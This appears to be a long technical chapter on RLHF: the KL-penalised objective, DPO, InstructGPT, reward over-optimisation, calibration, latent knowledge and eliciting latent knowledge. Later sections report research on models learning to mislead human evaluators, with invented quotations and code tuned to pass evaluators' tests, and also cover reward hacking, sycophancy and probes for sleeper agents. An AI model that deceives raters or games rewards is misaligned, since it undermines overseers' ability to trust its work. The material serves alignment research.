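At $\beta = 1$ the three weights are 0.70, $0.25 \times e = 0.68$ and $0.05 \times e^2 = 0.37$. Dividing each by their sum, 1.75, gives the probabilities in the table. The worst answer is still the most common, because it was so much more likely than the others under the reference model. The average reward has risen from 0.35 to 0.81, at a divergence of 0.25, so the objective is 0.56. Always giving answer C would raise the reward to 2 but the divergence to 3.0, so the objective would be −1. If $\beta$ is lowered to 0.25, the optimal policy gives C most of the time, with an average reward of 1.91 and a divergence of 2.5.

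Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 14. C scores two points higher, which at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or 7.4, and brings them to about 1 to 1.9. A smaller $\beta$ makes the reward count as stronger evidence, so at $\beta = 0.25$ the same two points multiply the odds by nearly 3,000.

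The evidence here is the supposition that the reward model would rate the reply highly, so the update adds no facts about the world. On this reading, a model trained with RLHF resembles the reference model conditioned on writing something that would score well. Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, and that some methods that aim for a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty.

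The mathematics is sound, but it describes training that reaches the optimum. A real run uses a finite network and limited samples, and usually stops early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats such limiting results as only suggestive of what happens in practice. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not yet explain why, in Anthropic's experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

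The formula also implies that an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. In practice, a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability. But if the right answer has a reference probability of one in a billion and scores 2 while everything else scores 0, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.25$ produces it only about once in 300,000 attempts. Researchers disagree about how much this limits what training can create.

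### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example at $\beta = 1$, the first term is $\log(0.21/0.05) = 1.44$ for answer C and $\log(0.40/0.70) = -0.56$ for answer A. The gap is 2, the same as the gap between their rewards. Anyone with the two sets of probabilities can therefore work out how much better one answer scored than another.

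Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible reply. But it is the same for all replies to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so it cancels. Putting the formula into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

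Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts with the policy equal to the reference model. The log-ratio of their probabilities is therefore zero for both replies, and the implied chance that raters prefer the chosen reply is 50%. Each update makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy orders wrongly. In experiments without that weighting, the model could degenerate into poor text.

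DPO removes both the reward model and the value network, and the policy does not have to generate text during training. Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO on tests of sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion weights. Its main weakness is that the comparisons stay fixed, so nobody judges the new replies the policy produces as it changes. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it can fall while the chosen reply becomes less likely, provided the rejected one becomes less likely still. Lambert describes a variant that counters this by adding an ordinary next-token term for the chosen reply.

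### InstructGPT

InstructGPT was the first prominent use of the full PPO procedure on a general-purpose language model. OpenAI started from GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion weights. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the reinforcement learning stage needed no new human labels. The policy generated 256,000 replies, about eight for each of its 31,000 prompts.

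Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3. Pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a million billion operations per second.

Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They chose the largest InstructGPT over the same GPT-3 model 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to behave. More than half of the requests, which came from OpenAI's customers, asked for open-ended writing or ideas. A small model that does what the user asked can easily beat a large one that doesn't, even without more knowledge.

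Reinforcement learning made the model worse on standard tests of reading, translation and common sense. The table gives scores for the largest models when the prompt contained worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pre-training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
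| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results of OpenAI's remedy. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also trained the policy on next-token prediction with text from GPT-3's original data, using eight pre-training examples for every scored reply. This added a third term to the objective, $\gamma$ times the average log probability of that text. The model recovered most of what it had lost, and raters liked its replies about as much as before. It recovered less when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the supervised model 15.8, and the model trained on the extra text 15.2. Because the supervised model also scored far below GPT-3, reinforcement learning was not the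 only cause of the loss.

OpenAI also tried a stronger KL penalty, raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model. The reward fell sharply, and the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the policy's own replies to customers' prompts, so it does not directly penalize changes in how the model would handle a reading test. A low divergence during training is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept its other abilities.

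### Over-optimisation

Even a carefully trained policy eventually learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Its score keeps rising while the real quality of its replies levels off and then falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Measuring overoptimization with human raters would take an enormous number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller proxy models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the policy's gold score.

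They did this in two ways. One was PPO, mostly with no KL penalty at all. The other, best-of-n sampling, involves no training: the policy writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

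with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The constant $a$ describes the early gain, and $b$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors eat it up. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance it is back where it began. For reinforcement learning it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and takes about 2.7 times that distance to lose the whole gain. The best-of-n curve passed a real test. The researchers chose its form using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

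Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the policy could move further before quality fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to replies unlike those the proxy had learned from. Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus well-behaved random error, selecting for high scores would partly select lucky errors, and quality would still rise, though more slowly than the score. But if longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. This suggests collecting fresh comparisons on the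 new replies as training proceeds. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score.

The researchers also found that, at a given divergence, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score but did not improve the gold score. The penalty made the policy converge earlier, much as stopping the run would have done. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* nonetheless takes it as a sign that the difference between an explicit penalty and early stopping may not matter much.

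The experiment defined the gold model's judgments as correct, so it left out the errors of human raters. A real run can suffer from both rater errors and over-optimization of the proxy. The policies were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

The same rise and fall occurs with DPO, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula may not mean much. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not stop over-optimisation.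 The errors come from learning preferences from limited data, which DPO also does.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

If the quality of replies follows a bell curve, the best of $n$ random replies beats the average by an amount that grows only as $\sqrt{\log n}$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different replies, so even perfect use of the data can only find the best of those. The divergence $K$ sets a separate ceiling on improvement over the average, proportional to $\sqrt{K}$. Developers should therefore let the policy drift further when they have more data, but only in proportion to $\log M$. Going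 from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles $\log M$, from 6.4 to 12.6. Leaving constants aside, 500 times as much data justifies about twice the divergence and raises the ceiling on improvement by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The rule explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ did just as well, so the experiments support very slow growth more firmly than the exact square root. The researchers selected or reweighted replies that a fixed model had already written. They did not train a policy, and no human raters took part.

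Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use the drift penalty as of 2026. Its use varies more when a program checks the answer. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits the penalty. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), on training a language model to play Go, keeps it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the objective with a penalty coefficient $\beta$ that may be zero. Three papers are too few to show which choice is more common.

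Dropping the penalty makes some sense when the reward comes from checking against a known answer. The policy can't change that answer, so there is less reason to worry about the policy leaving the region where the reward is accurate. But its solutions may still become less varied. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, an objective without a penalty gives the same score to a policy that solves a problem in ten ways and one that always uses the same way, provided they are equally accurate. The Bayesian interpretation also loses its formal basis, because nothing in the objective ties the result to the reference model's probabilities.

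Even without a penalty, the policy may stay fairly close to the starting model. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to arrive at one near the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model further and made it forget more. The model's divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about earlier tasks. A plausible reason reinforcement learning stays closer is that it trains on replies the policy already produces, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the policy towards text it would never have produced. InstructGPT is a reason for caution, since its scores on SQuADv2 and translation fell much further with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, even though the reinforcement learning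 run included a KL penalty.

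## What preference training does to latent knowledge

When a model scores worse on a reading test after reinforcement learning, it may have lost something it knew. Or it may still have the information but give the right answer a low probability, or give a different answer because raters preferred that kind. To find out which has happened, we need to separate three things that people call knowledge.

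Latent knowledge is the information a model stores, whether or not that information appears in its answers. A model stores a fact if some procedure can recover it from the model's weights or from its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a text. Storing a fact is separate from both the probabilities the model assigns and the answer it gives. For example, a model may store the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Asked which band played its first gig there, it may give "Oasis" a probability of 60%, or of 2%. It may also name another band despite storing the fact, while a model that doesn't store the fact may name Oasis by a lucky guess.

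### What the weights store

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its activations at every layer and token. Then they gave it a false statement with a different subject, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one activation with its counterpart from the true statement. If this moved the model's verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", information about the fact had passed through that point in the network. They repeated the swap at each layer and token to map where the model stores such facts.

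For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. Two models could store different content in the same places, so the researchers also copied activations from each model into the other. The base model's activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old representations of these facts usable and added new ones that the base model cannot use.

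Du and colleagues also looked for a "truth direction" by averaging a model's activations over true statements and subtracting the average over false ones. The difference works as a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from activations whether a statement is true. A probe made from the base model classified the post-trained model's activations with 81% to 99% accuracy, depending on the subject. Its accuracy was always within four percentage points of that of a probe made from the post-trained model itself.

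The same method did detect a change in how models refuse requests. Adding the post-trained model's "refusal direction" to its activations made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. So an inability to detect change is unlikely to explain the similar results for facts and truth. But the experiment used simple facts about cities, inventors and chemical symbols, so it could have missed damage to knowledge of obscure facts. It also tested post-training as a whole, so it could have missed damage from the preference stage that another stage repaired.

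Post-trained models also store facts that they do not tell. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. For each question, they collected plausible answers and paired every correct one with every incorrect one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability it assigns to the answer, or to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a probe on the activations. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe's $K$ is clearly higher than every external score's.

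One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Of six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were correct and four were incorrect, giving eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to write them put the correct answer first in three of the eight pairs, compared with five when the model was asked to judge each answer and all eight with the probe.

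Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions, so it could not have memorised the test facts. However, all three models had been through post-training, and Gekhman and colleagues did not test base models. The gap may have existed before post-training, so it is not evidence that preference training hides knowledge.

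Post-training can also add facts, though not very well. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of unfamiliar facts in supervised fine-tuning. The models learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than facts consistent with what they already knew, and as they learned them, their tendency to state falsehoods grew in proportion. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible reason from earlier research: after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that learned about a new mayor might then name her when asked about other cities. This evidence suggests that most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pre-training, and that later training mainly affects how well the model uses it.

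### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the loss of calibration widely known. It showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy much more closely before post-training than after. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* still cites the report as evidence of this.

Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by the model's confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the differences, with larger groups counting for more. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports these figures for MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning:

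| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed. If all of Gemma 3 27B's error is overconfidence, its average confidence after post-training was about 96%, even though it got more than half of the questions wrong.

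The objective of reinforcement learning makes some overconfidence predictable. Suppose there are many questions on which the base model gives one answer 70% and another 30%, and it is well calibrated, so the first answer is right 70% of the time. Training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, the first answer earns 0.7 and the second 0.3. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the original odds by $e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1}$:

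$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times e^{4} \approx 127$$

The policy now gives the first answer with a probability of 99.2%, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time. A forecaster should report 70%, but if each right answer earns a point, the best strategy is to always give the more likely one. The policy has lost no information about which answer is more likely, but its probabilities are now worse forecasts.

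*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* similarly attributes the poorer calibration of its DPO model to the fact that DPO, unlike supervised fine-tuning, does not use a proper scoring rule. But the preference stage cannot be the only cause. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, raised the error by another 2.7 points. The instruction-tuned models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. Knowledge of the subject cannot explain this difference, because the answer is the same in both cases.

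Much of the lost calibration is recoverable. In the example above, dividing the logarithm of the new odds by 5.7 turns 99.2% back into 70%. Temperature scaling works this way, applying one constant to all of a model's predictions and leaving the order of the answers unchanged. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), it reduced the calibration error of a model trained with DPO from 0.195 to 0.113, and further fine-tuning designed for calibration reduced it to 0.024. In the same experiments, a model trained only to lower its calibration error reached nearly zero by guessing at random, with 25% accuracy. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has kept its knowledge.

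### Predicting text and acting

Post-trained models also get worse at their original task of predicting the next token. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at prediction, not only on web pages and news but also on conversations with assistants, the kind of text that post-training focuses on.

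Preference training can make a model a worse predictor just by shifting probability toward preferred outputs. Suppose people begin thank-you letters in ten equally common ways. A base model that gives each opening 10% has an average loss of 2.3 nats. A tuned model that gives one opening 91% and each of the others 1% has an average loss of about 4.2 nats, though it can still produce all ten.

Li and colleagues found that when the tuned models continued their own text, the most probable next token had an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well below 70% for base models. But on text written by people, the tuned models spread their probability slightly more widely than the base models, so concentrated probability cannot explain all of the loss. The tuned models also did worse on a test that counts only how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one. Temperature scaling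 cannot fix this because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Li and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts to study diversity. They drew the base model's replies from a narrower range of likely tokens, so that the two models' replies had a similar overall variety of wording. The RLHF model still repeated itself much more from one reply to the next. On average, its most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the replies to a prompt. When asked to compare Python and JavaScript, it repeated several long passages word for word, in the same order, in nearly all of its replies, and varied the text between them. The researchers call these passages anchor spans and suggest that they serve as an implicit blueprint for the reply.

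Li and colleagues go on to argue that to act coherently, an agent must limit what it might do later. Planning is useful only if a choice made now affects what happens later, which for a language model includes the tokens it will write. If it samples them from a wide range, any one of them may take the text away from the plan. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of this at each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens keeps to the plan 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. An agent with a long task therefore has to make its later behaviour predictable to itself, whereas a good predictor of text has to preserve all the uncertainty about what people might write. They conclude that a model of fixed capacity must trade one ability against the other.

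The argument that agents need predictable behaviour is good, but the experiments are weaker evidence that RLHF models plan. Reward training narrows a policy even when the answer is a single word and there is nothing to plan, as in the example where 70% became 99%. Li and colleagues could also predict a tuned model's upcoming tokens from its activations more accurately than a base model's, but they acknowledge that this is partly because the tuned model's text is easier to predict. The trade-off also doesn't have to be severe. The same network could write predictably when it acts and spread its probability widely when someone asks for a forecast, if training rewards both. Li and colleagues suggest having an agent model consult a base model whenever it needs a prediction.

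### Is lost diversity lost knowledge?

A model that gives the same answer 100 times may have lost the alternatives, or may still contain them but no longer produce them. If it has lost a fact, asking again, rephrasing the question or rewarding correct answers to other questions should not recover it.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights on factual questions. The models had to answer without reasoning first and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer. None of the facts in the test questions appeared in the training questions, so the models could not have learned the test answers during training. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo, and from 21% to 34% for Qwen.

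The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question before training to see how often the correct one appeared. Among the questions the model initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those whose correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6% to 13% of those whose correct answer had never appeared. The untrained models could usually produce the same facts within 256 attempts, so reinforcement learning had mostly turned unlikely correct answers into the most likely ones. It made no real difference on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the models started at around 5% accuracy. The models may not store those facts, or may produce them too rarely for the reward to strengthen them.

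The experiment rewarded correctness, not raters' approval, so it is not evidence that ordinary RLHF makes facts easier to recall. DPO on fixed pairs of answers raised Llama's score on Natural Questions by only 0.3 points. But the results do show that a model's failure to give an answer, even in more than a hundred attempts, does not establish that it lacks the fact.

Larger models show a similar gap between what they store and what they can recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33%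 without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they stored but could not recall directly. The definitions create some of this gap, because a model had to pass only one of two tasks for a fact to count as stored, but had to answer all four questions for it to count as known. The long opening passage may also have made some answers easier to guess.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons why reasoning helps with questions that need no deduction. The extra tokens give the network more computation, whatever their content, and writing down related facts makes the correct answer easier to retrieve. If the model invents one of those related facts, however, its final answer is more likely to be false.

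For facts, the evidence suggests that preference training changes how likely a model is to give particular outputs, rather than causing widespread loss of knowledge. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also supports this. It found that the answers of Llama 2's chat version depended more on how a question was phrased than those of its base model, which suggests that access to the information had become less reliable. It is less clear whether RLHF preserves what a base model knows about how people write. Li and colleagues gave their base and RLHF models further next-token training on the texts used for testing, and the RLHF models still did worse. They may have lost the ability, or may need more training to recover it. Li and colleagues say only that recovering it is not trivial.

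### The guarded diamond

A model may store a fact, give it the right probability, and still tell the user something else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem of training a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Its main example is a vault that guards a diamond with cameras and automatic defences.

One network, the predictor, takes video from the vault and a plan for operating the defences, and predicts the video that will follow. A second system searches for plans whose predicted video still shows the diamond. Some of these plans stop the thief, but as *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* recounts, the video would also show a diamond if someone put a screen with a picture of one in front of the camera.

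The predictor may well have to represent the screen to predict the video correctly. An abstract for a talk by Christiano, posted by Gerlach, gives the comparison of a video model that works out the positions and speeds of objects because this helps it predict the next frame. The vault's owner wants to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there and get a truthful answer. The obvious way to train the predictor to do this is to have people judge its answers and reward those they think are correct.

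| What happens | What the camera shows | True answer | What a rater believes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The defences stop the thief | the diamond | it is there | it is there |
| The thief takes it in plain view | an empty stand | it is gone | it is gone |
| The thief puts up a screen and takes it | a diamond | it is gone | it is there |

Suppose one model answers from its own information about the diamond, and another gives the answer it predicts a rater would believe. Both earn the same reward when the rater's belief is correct, but when the rater is fooled, the rater rewards the false answer. If developers leave out every case in which raters might be fooled, both models earn a perfect score, so the reward doesn't favor the truthful one. Better cameras help until somebody finds a plan that fools raters despite them.

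RLHF has the same structure. With the rater who judged the answer about the home office, training on her approval favours the truth only to the extent that her beliefs are accurate. In sycophancy, training rewards agreement with the user's own beliefs.

The example assumes that the predictor has definite knowledge to elicit, which critics can doubt. A network may predict video very well without containing anything that corresponds neatly to "the diamond is gone". In the abstract of his talk, Christiano puts "knowledge" in quotation marks and makes the more modest claim that eliciting what a model knows would do much to make powerful AI safe to use, even if it worked only in the clearest cases, where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knows or struggle to put it into words.

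### Training that makes errors more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether human approval and correctness diverge in practice. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, another model of similar size had to solve difficult problems. Its reward depended only on the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with two or three simple tests.

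Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged work the models had produced before and after training, without being told which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The last column in the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
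| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on outputs from both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so carelessness does not explain the result.

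Training also changed the model's wrong answers. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence, which included made-up quotations with statistics, was more believable. Its wrong programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests that evaluators thought of. In one example, the program written before training passed 58% of the full set of tests. The one written after training passed 27%, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

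The flawed rewards were probably responsible. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' mistakes misled people far less often. However, the programming task used a deliberately weak check rather than a reward model learned from human comparisons, so that result is not RLHF in the strict sense. The time limits also matter, because people given an afternoon instead of three minutes would catch more errors in a passage of that length. But many of the votes and ratings that developers train on come from people who spend even less time.

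These results do not show that the models represented the right answers internally when they gave wrong ones. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns approval, so a model with no information about the right answer can still become more misleading by learning to use quotations and tidy arguments. Showing concealment would require finding the right answer in the model's activations while it argued for the wrong one.

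### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training can also make models more willing to admit ignorance, if the reward makes that worthwhile. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* explains, drawing on Kalai and colleagues (2025), guessing is always the better policy under such scoring. Yang and colleagues' experiment used this kind of reward, so the models learned to give their best guess every time.

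Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right expects to earn $p - k(1-p)$ by answering, so it should answer only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The threshold is 50% with $k = 1$, 75% with $k = 3$, and zero with no penalty. To follow this rule, a model needs an internal estimate of how likely it is to be right. Base models' good calibration suggests that they have such an estimate before post-training, and reinforcement learning could teach the model to act on it.

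Supervised fine-tuning may be able to do the same. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites earlier research in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of their training answers to unfamiliar questions. A model should therefore learn to admit ignorance if those training answers did so, and to state facts confidently if they did that instead.

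Both methods require the trainer to know which answers are right, or at least which ones the model is unsure about. But raters who cannot check a reply may reward a confident error over an honest "I don't know", and may also reward a model for claiming ignorance about something it could have answered. A policy that says "I don't know" more often is therefore not necessarily more honest.

### Finding the answer in the activations

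A probe of a model's internal activations can help when the model has the right information but fails to act on it. Gekhman and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to each of their questions and used a probe to select one, which raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer to the list wherever the model had failed to produce it, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

It does not yet solve the diamond problem, because both this probe and the one Du and colleagues used were trained on examples that people had labelled as true or false. In the third row of the diamond table, a rater watching the camera would give the wrong label. Developers would have to train the probe on easy cases and hope that it also worked on hard ones. Du and colleagues found that their probe carried over well from some subjects to others, but they used only statements that were easy to check.

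Wen and colleagues had less success. An existing type of probe had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at detecting flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write such programs when it saw a certain trigger. Wen and colleagues tried a more flexible version on their own RLHF models, and it did little better than chance. These models may have had no internal sign that their answers were wrong, or the probe may have been measuring the wrong one. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a probe's success at detecting deliberately planted deception is a poor guide to how well it will detect errors that arise from ordinary training.

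Some methods avoid using labels. Burns and colleagues, in earlier work cited by Du and colleagues, searched a model's activations for a signal that is logically consistent, as truth should be. If the signal marks "The diamond is in the vault" as true, it should mark the negation as false. This avoids training the probe directly on human mistakes. But a signal for what a rater would believe also passes this test, since a rater who accepts a statement normally rejects its negation.

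*BaseCal* (2026) has the narrower aim of recovering a sensible level of confidence from a post-trained model's hidden activations. It does this using the better-calibrated base model, again without labelled answers. Much of the lost calibration can be recovered this way, which is further evidence that post-training has changed what the model expresses more than what it stores. But a well-calibrated confidence is only a probability that the given answer is correct, and researchers can test it only on questions whose answers they know.

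## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out those the base model has

For stored facts, post-training mostly changes how often a model gives the right answer. Skills could be different, because a model that practises against a reward might discover a method it never saw in text. This matters for long tasks because the base model limits what an agent can learn much more if reinforcement learning only makes existing skills reliable than if it creates new ones.

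The Chinese company DeepSeek made the question prominent in January 2025 when it released R1-Zero alongside DeepSeek-R1. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, says this showed that large-scale reinforcement learning alone can induce step-by-step reasoning. But the base model had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people reason through problems, so reinforcement learning may have created the skill or only made the model use an existing skill more often.

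### A test that separates creation from elicitation

Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what it means for a base model to have an ability already. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, count a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero. They conclude that RLHF only amplifies existing abilities, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives zero probability to any reply that has zero probability under the reference model.

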